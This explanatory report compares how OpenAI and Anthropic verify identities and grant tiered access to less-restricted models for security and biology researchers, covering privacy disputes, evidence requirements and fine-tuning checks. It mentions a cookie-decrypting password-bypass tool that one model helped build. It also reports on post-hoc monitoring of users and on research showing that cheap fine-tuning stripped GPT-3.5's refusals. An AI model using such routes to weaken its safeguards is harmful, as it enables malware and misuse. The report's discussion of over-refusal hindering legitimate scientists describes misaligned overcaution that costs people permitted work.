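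The companies differ more in what happens next. Anthropic gives people several attempts and then a help form, and applicants rejected by its security program can reapply after seven days. OpenAI doesn't let anyone override a result manually and gives no further details about a decision. Whether someone can retry or appeal depends on the product. Around August 2026, OpenAI allowed neither for Daybreak, although people could restart the process if it stalled for technical reasons.

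Posts on OpenAI's forum describe individuals' experiences with verification. They can't be used to estimate a failure rate, since people who pass have little reason to post, and neither company's help page gives one. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a customer who signs as Mike L describes receiving a confirmation from Persona on August 8, 2025, after which OpenAI refused access without giving a reason or a second chance. The security researcher whose Daybreak application failed after a successful Persona check reported a very similar experience. The applicant in *Requesting Staff Assistance* had photographed an ID on a screen instead of the card itself and asked OpenAI's staff for help after the rejection.

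In *My API key test Null because I can’t validate org*, a developer's verification session timed out. OpenAI's support team suggested generating a new link, then listed eight possible reasons for a failed verification and said it did not support retries. The developer protested, and the access problem was later solved, though the developer never learned who had fixed it.

Splitting the work between two companies makes such problems harder to resolve. Persona examines the documents, while OpenAI decides who is eligible. When one user in the 2025 thread contacted Persona about a broken verification link, Persona advised the user to ask the company that had requested the check. The user had already been waiting days for an answer from OpenAI.

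One argument for keeping the reasons vague is that a detailed explanation would show impostors what to fix. This makes sense when a company suspects fraud, but much less sense when a photo is blurry, because an explanation would do little harm and would let an honest person try again.

Verification can also fail through no fault of the applicant. In 2026 OpenAI found a technical problem in its own verification process, corrected it and removed access from the affected individual Daybreak accounts. It apologized and invited people to apply again under the current requirements, but did not promise to restore their access. Relying on such approval is therefore risky for a researcher in the middle of a project.

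### The privacy dispute

People who verify their identity submit a picture of an identity document and often one of their face, and an outside company stores both. Users can't change their faces after a leak the way they can change a password. Some participants in the GPT-5 thread refused to give Persona a photograph for this reason, and one complained that OpenAI had not mentioned the biometric requirement before taking payment for the API.

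Persona's own security became an issue in February 2026, after vmfunc and two other researchers found 2,456 source files (about 53 megabytes) from its website on a publicly accessible server intended for government work. *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* (Gioino, 2026) reported that the code described 269 possible checks, including facial comparisons with watchlists and searches for news linking a person to terrorism or espionage. Many readers assumed that every selfie went through these checks.

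Persona says the files contained code and no customer records. According to the company's account in *Post-incident review* (Harris, 2026), it took the site down within an hour of learning about the researchers' post and found that no customer data or internal systems had been affected. Persona also told Malwarebytes that no customer uses all 269 checks (*Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say*, 2026). Song admitted to vmfunc that publishing the code was an oversight, but denied sending OpenAI users' data to financial crime authorities or having any relationship with the US immigration agency ICE. The exposure is therefore evidence of careless engineering at a company that holds passports, but it doesn't show that any were leaked.

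A leak of that kind happened at Discord, a chat platform, in 2025. Gioino reported that hackers obtained the government IDs of more than 70,000 people who had complied with its age checks. Discord said the attackers had broken into an outside contractor, 5CA, and that the breach affected only users who had contacted its customer support or trust and safety teams. The case is relevant to any verification program, although Discord is not an AI company and Persona was not the contractor. Support staff may need to see documents when someone disputes a decision, and every extra copy can be stolen. Anthropic limits this risk by having its staff review records on Persona's platform, without copying the images to its own systems.

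Deleting the images sooner would limit the damage from a breach. Song told vmfunc that Persona keeps data for three years at most and that OpenAI's limit is one year. Anthropic says it decides how long Persona keeps the data, but its help page gives no period. Users have to take such limits on trust, and companies don't always describe them consistently. Discord told users that vendors would delete ID documents quickly, in most cases immediately after confirming an age, but a page it later removed said Persona might store submitted information for up to seven days.

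The limits on how companies use the data are also looser than they first appear. Anthropic promises on its help page to use verification data only to confirm who someone is. Further down, the same page also allows Anthropic to use the data to meet legal and safety obligations, and its partners to use it for fraud prevention. An earlier version named Persona as the only outside company with access and required it to delete data within Anthropic's limits. The newer version refers to "fraud prevention partners" and doesn't explicitly require them to delete data, though Anthropic still says that it sets the retention rules. Fraud checks often involve several firms, so none of this is sinister, but applicants can't tell from the page how many companies will handle their passports.

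One user in the 2025 thread argued that OpenAI's process broke an Oregon law on scanning driver's licenses. The law, as quoted there, lets a business scan a license to verify a customer who pays by a method other than cash, but forbids storing the data. If photographing a license counts as scanning, the objection applies more strongly to storing the data than to the check itself.

Users would still lose their anonymity if Persona improved its security. Once a company has verified an account, it can connect a real name to every prompt sent from it. Forrester expected OpenAI to want this ability for cases where dangerous requests get past its safeguards. The same record could expose a journalist's research or an employee's questions about reporting an employer. Anthropic says it shares verification data with outsiders when valid legal processes require it. Song answered vmfunc's questions about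 retention but did not answer whether police could obtain the data of people who had been screened and refused.

People who object to showing ID can use the models and features that don't require it. That is a reasonable answer when the alternative to verification is refusing everyone, as it often is with exploit development. It is a weaker answer for a general-purpose image model, where a developer may have to submit a face scan to make illustrations for a children's book. OpenAI needs less information from advertisers and asks for less, requiring them to verify a business but not to scan anyone's face.

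## Access tiers for security researchers

A security researcher who passes an identity check still needs approval for a particular tier, and the tier determines how much help the model gives. OpenAI split its program into two tiers in August 2026, and Anthropic split its own into three in October. Both companies currently let individuals get help with defensive work, but they generally reserve help with breaking into systems for organizations, which have to make a stronger case for it.

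### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program used to have a single level of access. In July 2026, Anthropic described it as a free program for professionals whose legitimate work was affected by the safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models. Mythos, the company's strongest model for security, was available separately to members of Project Glasswing. On October 6, Anthropic created the three tiers and included Mythos in all of them. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives an idea of what members gain. Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6% on the CVE Rediscovery test (CVE numbers identify publicly reported software flaws), compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off.

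Since every tier has the same models, the tiers differ in which safeguards Anthropic relaxes. These were Anthropic's rules in early December 2026:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis, building ways to detect attacks, sorting and confirming vulnerabilities | Authorized penetration testing and red teaming, imitating known attackers, developing exploits and offensive tools | Authorized testing of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
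| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations only | Organizations only |
| User limit | None by default, but an individual's access covers only that person | 75 | 25 |
| Evidence | Identity or business verification, a description of the work | Verification, plus proof of security testing work | Verification, proof of authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access doesn't allow |
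| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews were taking longer | None |

Defense Access suits most applicants, including bug bounty hunters, who earn rewards by reporting flaws to the affected companies. Programmers who only want to review code or patch known flaws don't need to apply.

The evidence required for Red Team Access depends on the kind of applicant. A company with its own red team must show that it runs a serious security program, for example with a current security audit or a paid bug bounty program at least a year old. It must also name the team and its leader, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. To show that the team does this work, it must provide certifications, published research or a redacted test report. Government red teams must meet the same requirements, except for the proof of a wider security program.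 A company that hires outside testers can't apply on their behalf, so the testing firm must apply itself.

Each organization is limited to 75 users, including every administrator of its Claude Console account (the account for programmers who build on Claude). Members can add only people from the team named in the application. If an organization exceeds the limit, all its Console workspaces lose access until it has 75 or fewer users again. A consultancy with 200 testers therefore has to choose which of them get access.

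Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids, aircraft operating systems and transfers between banks. A company doesn't qualify just by running a power grid, since most of its security staff do defensive work. Anthropic reviews every application for this tier together with the US government, but doesn't say which agency takes part or whether that agency can veto an applicant. Joint review is a sensible precaution for tools that could cut off a city's electricity, but it also means that a grid operator outside the US needs a review involving a foreign government before it can use Claude this way on its own equipment.

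Anthropic bans certain activities, including denial-of-service attacks and extortion, in every tier, even when the target's owner consents. Testing whether a website can survive a flood of traffic is common, but a client that wants this test would apparently have to use another tool.

Anthropic has changed several rules since the October launch. An earlier version of the program's help page gave a target of seven business days for all applications. Anthropic also used to place each applicant in the highest tier that the evidence supported, but applicants now choose a tier themselves.

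The earlier version also included more reasons why Anthropic might exclude an organization. Anthropic considered whether a government could force the organization to hand over its access, and it was more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. The December version omits these reasons. Anthropic may still apply the same criteria, but rejected applicants now have less information about why they might have been rejected.

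### OpenAI's Blue and Red tiers

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program, now part of Daybreak, began by offering individual models to selected defenders. After GPT-5.4-Cyber in April 2026, OpenAI offered a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber in May to people responsible for securing critical infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). A source told Axios that GPT-5.5-Cyber was about as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

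*OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (Axios, 2026) reported in August that many defenders were still experiencing high refusal rates across the leading models. In *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* (Poireault, 2026), Alex Goller of the security company Illumio said that staff at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, couldn't use frontier models while responding to a break-in. Goller thought the new Blue tier fixed this, but it does so only for teams that already have access, because even a two-day review is too slow for a team that applies after finding an intruder.

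OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two access tiers on August 10. Daybreak Blue gives approved users OpenAI's general-purpose models with fewer restrictions on defensive work. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security, which help with penetration testing and exploit development.

The tiers work differently because lifting the safeguards outside the model doesn't remove the refusals the model has learned. In August, OpenAI said that Blue removed the outer safeguards. In its more cautious November guidance, OpenAI said that most existing safeguards still applied under Blue.

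OpenAI measured the difference with a set of sensitive requests, including some about bypassing logins and combining several flaws into one attack. The general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue users. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Red, completed 95.0%. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed 57.3%, so before August even defenders with a specialized model would have met many refusals on such work.

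These figures show that Blue is the wrong tier for someone who writes exploits, but not that it is useless. OpenAI chose requests that Blue isn't meant to cover, and it gave no comparable figures for malware analysis or incident response.

One of OpenAI's examples shows how much Red permits. It is a request for a tool that bypasses a Mac's password prompts and decrypts the cookies saved by the Chrome browser. GPT-5.6-Cyber helped, while GPT-5.5-Cyber and both versions of Sol refused. Stolen cookies can let someone into an account without its password, so the tool would be useful to criminals as well as testers.

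Red changes which requests the model will accept more clearly than it changes the model's abilities. OpenAI's own results for GPT-5.6-Cyber were mixed, although Poireault reported that it beat OpenAI's other models at every task. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better at turning known flaws into working exploits and at judging the severity of new ones. Sol, the public model, did better on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities and on a harder exploit test that limited each attempt to 300 turns. Sol therefore already has much of the ability that Red unlocks.

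Neither tier has the same effect on every model. OpenAI's rules at the end of November 2026 were:

| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, except in an organization that also has Red approval | Reduced refusals |
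| GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval |

Most Blue users have to choose between the newest model and the most helpful one. For example, a malware analyst with Blue access can use GPT-6.2 Astra under the same safeguards that apply to the public, or use the older GPT-6 Sol and get fewer refusals.

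The exception in the second row is the main change to the tiers since mid-November. In its mid-November guidance, OpenAI offered reduced refusals on Astra only to Red users and said it was working on extending them to Blue. That was still the rule around November 21, but by the end of the month OpenAI had extended the reduced refusals to Blue users inside organizations that also have Red approval. A bank with Red approval can now keep most of its security staff on Blue and still give them the less restricted Astra, but the change doesn't help independent researchers.

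GPT-6 Cyber amounts to a third tier. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, published on November 5, describes a model trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. Red approval doesn't include access to the model. An organization must get separate approval and have OpenAI verify its security setup before using it.

Buyers can't use the published CyScenarioBench scores to tell whether GPT-6 Cyber or Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 is better, because each company's scores come from different tasks. In Anthropic's results, Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% and GPT-6 Cyber scored 61%.

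### How the two programs compare

Both companies now limit individuals to the lower tier, but Anthropic's lower tier offers them more. Defense Access lets them use Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's strongest security model, with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, while OpenAI's Daybreak Blue reduces refusals only on models up to GPT-6 Sol and Luna. Defense Access also covers confirming vulnerabilities, which bug bounty hunters may have to do before they are paid. OpenAI puts exploit validation in Red, which is closed to individuals.

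OpenAI appears to have tightened its rules for individuals. In August it said that Blue and Red were available to "approved individuals and organizations". By November, individuals could no longer apply for Red, although some had access as an exception. OpenAI also requires individuals to be at least 18, and it doesn't offer Daybreak in every region.

The companies also differ in how they handle government access. Anthropic accepts government red teams for Red Team Access. OpenAI has a separate government track, which its August terms restrict to defensive work for an approved government mission or for infrastructure that a government has designated as protected. Contractors can use the track for that work but not for their own corporate security.

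Anthropic has clearer rules for client work. Its basic approval covers only an organization's own code, products and infrastructure, plus independent bug bounty work. Members need separate approval for each service or product they offer clients. Anthropic accepts applications for managed services, in which the member's own staff use Claude and the client receives only finished work that those staff have reviewed. Since October, it has also accepted applications for some defensive products, provided customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. Members still can't offer products in which customers write their own prompts.

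OpenAI tells members not to use Daybreak for customers or outside users, but says they may test systems they don't own if they have explicit authorization. A testing firm could read these rules as allowing its staff to examine a client's network as long as the client never uses the model, or as forbidding the work altogether. The August terms support the first reading, since they let a customer's own personnel do authorized security testing and forbid sharing or selling access. A firm that relies on this reading should get it confirmed in writing. Companies that want to build OpenAI's security models into their own products can use the separate partner program described in OpenAI's *Daybreak*.

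Approved users of both programs still run into blocks. Anthropic warns members that, while it works to reduce false positives, its classifiers may stop work that their tier allows. It relaxes only the security safeguards, so members who ask about biological viruses get the same treatment as anyone else. OpenAI says it may block even Red users' requests if the requests look high-risk or too ambiguous to complete safely.

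Approved users can still be blocked for reasons other than the content of their request, such as when nobody has turned on their new access or they have chosen the wrong model. A Blue user who asks GPT-6.2 Astra to analyze malware can get a refusal that looks like a mistake but follows the rules.

Google, Amazon and Microsoft also sell access to some of these models through their cloud services, but buyers must still be vetted. Anthropic still approves members who use Claude on Google Cloud, for example, and OpenAI approves those who use Daybreak through Amazon. These arrangements differ from a program for a cloud company's own models, such as Google's Gemini.

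It is less clear whether Google or other developers run an equivalent program. In June, Axios reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) that leading AI companies were converging on selective access, which gave them a say in which defenders get the best tools. Its examples were OpenAI's program and one that Anthropic was still preparing.

### One application from start to finish

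Suppose a three-year-old firm with eight testers wants to use Claude for penetration tests. Its clients are mostly local businesses. It has no testing accreditation and has never received public credit for finding a flaw.

Red Team Access requires a Claude Enterprise or Claude Console account, and a firm on the cheaper Team plan can get only Defense Access. An account administrator applies for the whole firm, completes the business and identity checks, and confirms that the firm has the required account security.

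The firm then has to prove that it really tests security. An established firm needs only one item in its own name:

- A recent credit for a publicly reported flaw.
- A listing as an organization that can assign CVE numbers.
- Full membership in FIRST, an international association of incident response teams.
- A recognized testing accreditation, such as CREST.

Because this firm has none of these, it needs everything on a second list:

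- A business registration at least one year old.
- Public information about its testing services.
- At least two testers with offensive security certifications.
- A redacted statement of work, a redacted test report or a client reference from the last 12 months.

The firm's website can serve as the public information. For the certifications, the firm should link to the issuer's directory, because Anthropic says a LinkedIn profile or screenshot usually isn't enough. The names also have to match. If a tester earned a certificate under a maiden name, for example, the firm should explain this before submitting the application, since it can't edit it afterwards.

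If the firm meets the requirements for Defense Access, it gets that tier, ideally within two days, while Anthropic reviews the rest. Its testers can then analyze malware or check their own systems for flaws, but they can't yet develop exploits. Anthropic aims to complete the Red Team review within two weeks, but high demand was causing delays in early December. Meeting every listed requirement doesn't guarantee approval.

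Red Team Access alone doesn't allow the firm to run a penetration test for a client. The test counts as external use, so the firm also has to register it as a managed service. In that application, the firm explains how the service runs, who operates Claude and what clients receive, and names a security contact and a company officer who signs off on the application. Anthropic aims to review these applications in about a week. If the firm waits for Red Team approval before applying, it needs at least three weeks in total. The firm can be removed from the program if it starts client work early.

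The firm should also check its contracts with clients before it begins. Anthropic retains data from Mythos models for 30 days by default, and the only exemption mentioned in its rules is for internal use. Details of a client's unfixed flaws may therefore remain on Anthropic's servers for a month, and some clients will not agree to that.

### What the evidence can establish

Most of this evidence concerns the firm's track record. Requiring a registration at least a year old excludes a company created last month to get access. A reference shows that a client has already trusted the firm with its systems. A reviewer can look up a certification in a public directory, but a test report with the client's name removed is hard to verify.

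Certification also shows that a tester can break into systems, but a capable criminal could show the same. It helps Anthropic distinguish working professionals from curious amateurs, though it doesn't help much against the skilled attackers who could do the most harm with the model.

The evidence's other main benefit is accountability, because it ties any misuse to a named firm. Under OpenAI's August terms, a customer that gives false information breaches the contract. If someone uses its access in violation of the terms, the customer must cover the resulting claims against OpenAI, without the usual limits on liability. These terms give an established company with assets and a reputation good reason to supervise its staff. The threat of liability is weaker for a tiny firm with no assets, and it doesn't deter someone who plans to disappear.

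None of this can show what the firm will do after approval. An honest firm may later hire a dishonest tester or change owners. OpenAI partly addresses this by requiring customers to report material changes to the information in their applications, but it relies on them to do so.

Authorization is even harder to verify in advance, because each job needs its own. A statement of work from last spring proves that one client agreed to one test. When the firm asks Claude to attack a different network in the autumn, Anthropic has only the firm's word that the owner has agreed. Training a model to stay within its assigned scope, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Cyber, helps keep it out of systems that nobody asked it to test, but doesn't help when the user has lied about the scope. Goller argued that the controls that matter are in the infrastructure where an AI agent runs, because an organization can see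 what the agent does there and limit what it can reach. This is good advice for an honest firm worried about an agent going too far, but a dishonest firm controls its own infrastructure and can leave those limits off.

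## Access tiers for biology researchers

Individuals can join the lower tier of OpenAI's and Anthropic's security programs, but a biologist working alone has almost no equivalent. OpenAI offers its biology programs only to organizations and university labs. In September 2026, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 to vetted "individuals and organizations" in security and the life sciences. On its November page for Mythos 5.2, however, Anthropic mentioned vetted organizations in some places and vetted life scientists in others, without saying whether a scientist can apply alone.

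### Why the companies vet institutions

Growing a virus takes a laboratory, materials and trained staff, whereas a bug bounty hunter can do serious work with a laptop. Most people with a legitimate reason to ask detailed questions about growing viruses therefore work for an institution. That institution usually has a committee that reviews risky experiments, rules about who may enter which laboratory, and someone responsible for enforcing them. An AI company can ask about these controls more easily than it can judge whether an experiment is safe.

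OpenAI is particularly interested in how an institution supervises its own staff. The terms in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* list controls, and the applicant ticks the ones it has and promises to keep them for as long as it has access. The controls include a way to report misconduct, such as an anonymous channel; basic precautions against insiders, such as background checks where appropriate and regular reviews of who has access; and a named person who watches for insider threats and oversees use of the program. The institution must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects that someone has misused its access or obtained access without permission.

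These precautions address the main weakness of vetting institutions. Vetting a university keeps out people with no connection to a laboratory, but those inside already have the equipment and training to act on a dangerous answer. A malicious employee could therefore do more harm with the model than most outsiders. Colleagues are more likely than OpenAI to notice something wrong.

OpenAI mostly has to rely on what the institution tells it. It can ask for more documents, and a false statement breaches the contract, so a university has good reason to answer honestly. But a university can truthfully report that it has a misconduct policy even if nobody follows it.

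Vetting institutions also excludes some people who pose little risk. A bioinformatician who analyzes public genome data from home is less dangerous without a laboratory, but is also harder to approve because there is no facility to secure and no biosafety committee to vouch for the work.

### OpenAI's first two programs

OpenAI's original program, described in *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, is for select institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. They apply through their account representative. OpenAI considers each institution's biosafety and security controls and its intended use. Approved institutions get more detailed answers to dual-use questions, but OpenAI still blocks anything associated with building weapons or with other acute risks, and monitors for abuse.

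Trusted Access for Biology Research, which has a public application form, gives vetted organizations fuller use of OpenAI's main models for biology. OpenAI directs those that need its most capable biology models to GPT-Rosalind instead. Applicants must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply. The research must also fit the institution's mission, so a vaccine company can make its case more easily than a software company that wants to study viruses.

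Besides laboratory research, the permitted activities include public-health work, regulatory compliance, supervised teaching and "life-sciences diligence", which presumably means investors examining a biotech company. However, each customer may use the program only for the activities in its approved application, so a lab approved to develop a diagnostic test can't use that approval to design a vaccine. Customers must also tell OpenAI about any material change.

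OpenAI doesn't list the requests that its models still refuse under this program, so applicants can't tell in advance whether approval would unblock the work they need it for. The terms also leave most of the risk with the customer. OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion without a refund, and it can change the terms by posting new ones. As with Daybreak, customers must cover claims that result from misuse, except for government bodies that the law forbids from agreeing to this.

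### GPT-Rosalind

GPT-Rosalind is a separate family of models for the life sciences. OpenAI launched it on April 16 as a preview for Enterprise customers in the United States (*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). Early customers included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna. OpenAI opened it to eligible organizations worldwide on September 11 and began charging its published prices on October 5.

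OpenAI requires an organization to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit and to have controls against misuse. The organization must also restrict access to approved users in a secure environment.

By November, OpenAI had divided GPT-Rosalind into two tiers, which it describes in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*:

| | Rosalind Discovery | Rosalind Research |
|---|---|---|
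| Intended work | Everyday science, such as reviewing literature, analyzing data, interpreting protocols and planning experiments | Frontier biological work |
| Models | Rosalind 5.5 with safeguards specific to this tier | GPT-5.5 Rosalind Research and, for a limited set of organizations, GPT-6 Rosalind Research |
| Monitoring | Stricter than in Research | Less strict than in Discovery |
| Moving up | Needs a further review and approval | Already the higher tier |

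OpenAI monitors Discovery, the less powerful tier, more closely than Research. It doesn't explain why, but it probably vets Research customers more thoroughly and so trusts them more afterwards. If so, closer monitoring lets OpenAI admit organizations to Discovery that it knows less about. The disadvantage is that customers with the most capable models are monitored less closely, so a mistake in approving one of them would matter more.

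The applicant must have authority to represent the organization but doesn't have to be an administrator of its OpenAI account. They complete the organizational verification and describe the research and its intended use. After OpenAI's review, a verified owner or administrator accepts the terms and prices and authorizes activation. A workspace owner then has to make sure the right people have permission to use the model. For GPT-6 Rosalind Research, Enterprise workspaces also start with a two-week preview in which the model is off unless an administrator enables it. Scientists at an approved organization may therefore still not see the model in the menu.

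Both tiers cover internal work only. An approved company can build research tools for its own scientists, though it needs separate approval to use the API. It can't put GPT-Rosalind in a product for customers. Members of Anthropic's security program, by contrast, can apply to use Claude in services for clients.

Academic labs at US universities have a separate route, the Rosalind Academic Plan. The scientist in charge of the lab (the principal investigator) or a designated lab lead applies and then controls who has access. The plan includes free seats but no API access, and it doesn't automatically include Enterprise privacy arrangements. If the university has an Enterprise agreement with OpenAI, the lab has to apply through that agreement instead. One lab's approval doesn't extend to other labs at the university, even if they share an email domain.

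Researchers without approval can still use some of the related software. OpenAI offers everyone a plugin that connects its main models to more than 50 scientific databases and tools, and a workspace for tasks such as checking the quality of genetic sequencing data. This division is sensible because the plugin mostly saves scientists from searching the databases by hand.

### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

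Anthropic took longer to open a route for biologists. When it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, i-SCOOP's *Claude Fable 5* reported that a trusted-access program for biology would open in the coming weeks. On August 27, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced that the company had enrolled the program's first participants. Anthropic named the program in September, and by November it was inviting life scientists to apply.

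In the August announcement, Anthropic told biologists and chemists that they would have to keep using its Opus models for now. It also offered 10,000 free or discounted seats to scientists around the world. Principal investigators at academic and nonprofit institutions could verify their position and then add their labs. This verification reduced what they paid for Claude but didn't unlock Fable for biology.

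Anthropic also gives researchers free credits through its AI for Science program. It considers the applicant's credentials and institution, and screens the project for possible harmful uses. It doesn't offer participants nonpublic models, which it says would be hard to sustain in a free program with so many applicants. A biologist could therefore pass Anthropic's biosecurity screening, receive up to $50,000 in credits, and still have to apply again to use the company's best model on the same project.

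The Life Sciences Verification Program lets members use Mythos with safeguards designed for professional research and development. The other safeguards, including those for security, stay on. In June, i-SCOOP described a plan to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards altogether. In September, Anthropic referred more cautiously to safeguards "designed for" this work, which would allow it to keep blocking the most dangerous requests.

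Unconfirmed reports describe two kinds of grant. A team would renew a standard grant every year, while a high-risk grant would lift the life-science blocks for a single project and need renewal every six months. Anthropic doesn't give these terms in its September announcement or on its November page for Mythos 5.2, so applicants should ask for the current terms before planning a project.

The US government helped Anthropic develop the program and enroll its first participants. Anthropic doesn't explain what this help involved, such as whether officials suggested participants, checked names against government records or could reject someone. This matters to applicants because a rejected lab can try to persuade Anthropic to reconsider, but has little hope of persuading an agency it can't identify.

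### Monitoring instead of blocking

The 30 days of data that Anthropic keeps from Mythos models become more important when the safeguards are relaxed. In June, i-SCOOP reported that the company would use this data only for safety, log every time a person looked at it, and delete it afterwards in almost all cases.

Reviewing requests afterwards is particularly useful in biology. A criminal can use a working exploit within minutes, but someone who gets dangerous biological advice still has to obtain materials and do the laboratory work. If a reviewer notices a worrying conversation the next day, there may still be time to act. Anthropic can also review a series of requests together, which may reveal a purpose that no single request does.

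The disadvantage is that nobody can take back an answer once the user has read it. A 30-day limit also makes it harder to recognize a project spread over several months. For the few requests that would help only with a weapon, blocking is safer and hardly affects legitimate researchers. OpenAI blocks such requests in its Special Access Program.

Some institutions can't easily accept monitoring because their work involves patient records or unpublished results. Anthropic doesn't mention extending the security program's exemption from data retention to life scientists. It has designed an alternative called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which runs automated checks on data that stays in the customer's own storage. By default, the customer does any human review itself. This protects the data, but an institution would have to investigate its own scientists, so the quality of its internal oversight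 would matter even more.

OpenAI doesn't automatically turn on zero data retention for organizations it approves for GPT-Rosalind, and it advises customers to confirm which protections apply before they add research data.

### Approving a team or a project

An AI company can approve a team for all its biology work or for one project at a time. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research falls between the two because it approves an organization only for the activities in its application. Anthropic's reported high-risk grant would be narrower than OpenAI's program.

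Project approval lets a reviewer compare requests with the approved work. If someone on a team approved to improve a flu vaccine starts asking about an unrelated toxin, the request stands out, even though it might be routine for a toxicologist. Project approval also limits what a thief can do with a stolen account without attracting attention.

But research often changes course. The flu team might find that its vaccine causes an unexpected reaction and have a legitimate reason to ask about toxins. Under a narrow grant, it would have to wait for a new approval first. Renewal every six months could also interrupt a year-long experiment. Project approval is therefore easiest to justify for the small amount of work that is dangerous enough to need it, while team approval suits everyday biology better.

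### Limits by country

Suppose two small university labs, one in Ohio and one in Brazil, want to use AI to study how a common virus evolves. In late 2026, the Ohio lab can apply for OpenAI's academic plan and its free seats, unless its university already has an Enterprise agreement. The Brazilian lab can't use the academic plan. It can apply for GPT-Rosalind only if its institution is eligible and has an Enterprise or Business agreement, which a small university may not be able to afford.

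Anthropic offers its discounted seats to scientists in both countries, but the seats don't include Mythos. In September, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 only to organizations in the United States and said that it was working with the government to expand access at home and abroad. On its November page for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic doesn't repeat the restriction or say that foreign applicants are eligible.

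OpenAI opened GPT-Rosalind worldwide ten days after Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI describes no government role in reviewing applicants. Anthropic was more cautious about foreign scientists, possibly because a US export order had recently forced it to suspend its models. Limiting access by country is a crude way to judge risk, since a well-run institute in São Paulo may supervise its staff better than a careless startup in Boston.

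### Whether the best models are closed to ordinary biology

Biologists can fairly complain that these restrictions cover much more than weapons. Fable blocks professional drug development as well as work on dangerous pathogens. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers" doing beneficial work.

The companies' best defense is that they don't know how much their models would help an attacker. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic believed that Mythos 5 couldn't replace human expertise in developing chemical or biological weapons, but found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level technical knowledge could use the model to develop them. If they could, many more people would be capable of an attack.

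Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 through expert misuse attempts, automated tests, and an exercise in which biologists with PhD-level knowledge worked with AI experts. The company found the model more capable than Mythos 5 but still short of the next risk level in its safety policy. This is reassuring about the model's danger, but it doesn't settle the question about undergraduates, because people with PhD-level training already know much of what a novice would need to ask.

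It is also unclear how much the restrictions hinder honest scientists. Mythos 5.1 designed proteins to attach to 12 different targets, and nearly half of the designs worked in laboratory tests, compared with a typical rate of 10% to 15%. That could save a drug developer many failed experiments. But the less restricted alternatives are also good. In Anthropic's later test of protein design, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. Anthropic doesn't give a score for Opus with its usual safeguards, so an ordinary user may lose more than this 2.5-point difference.

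The gap almost disappears in a broader test of scientific computing, where Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% with its safeguards on and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. A physicist or climate scientist would hardly notice the difference. The restrictions mainly affect professional biologists and chemists, so an average across all sciences understates the effect on them.

OpenAI's early results for GPT-Rosalind are similarly mixed. OpenAI reported that the model beat GPT-5.4, its general-purpose model at the time, on 6 of 11 kinds of research task, so scientists without access to GPT-Rosalind were at no disadvantage on the other five. In another test, which used unpublished genetic sequences from Dyno Therapeutics, the best of GPT-Rosalind's ten attempts at predicting what a sequence would do ranked above 95% of human experts. Scientists who don't already know the answer can't always tell which attempt is best,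 so the model would probably perform less well in everyday use.

Wrongly blocking a vaccine researcher usually wastes time, while helping someone start an epidemic could kill a great many people, and human bodies can't be patched like software. This is a strong argument for checking who is asking, but a weaker one for offering no access route at all, which was the situation for most biologists who wanted to use Anthropic's best models in the summer of 2026. OpenAI points out that a new drug takes about 10 to 15 years to go from target discovery to approval in the United States, and that gains early in this process compound later. If that is right, delays to legitimate research also lead to deaths, although nobody can identify the people affected.

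## Checks on customers who fine-tune models

The security and biology programs control what a finished model will answer, but fine-tuning changes the model itself. A customer uploads examples of good answers, the provider trains its model further on them, and the customer gets a private version. An insurer might upload thousands of old letters so that the model writes in the company's style. The private version may also answer some requests that the developer trained the original to refuse.

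Identity checks never became standard for customers who fine-tune models. In 2025 OpenAI introduced a check for one fine-tuning method on one model. It has since retired that model and begun closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. Other large providers screen the training data, invite selected customers, or sell fine-tuning through ordinary accounts.

### How training weakens refusals

The best-known evidence that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards dates from 2023, when researchers from Stanford, Princeton, Virginia Tech and IBM fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. According to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, they needed only a handful of examples and less than a dollar to make the model comply with many kinds of harmful request, including requests for malware.

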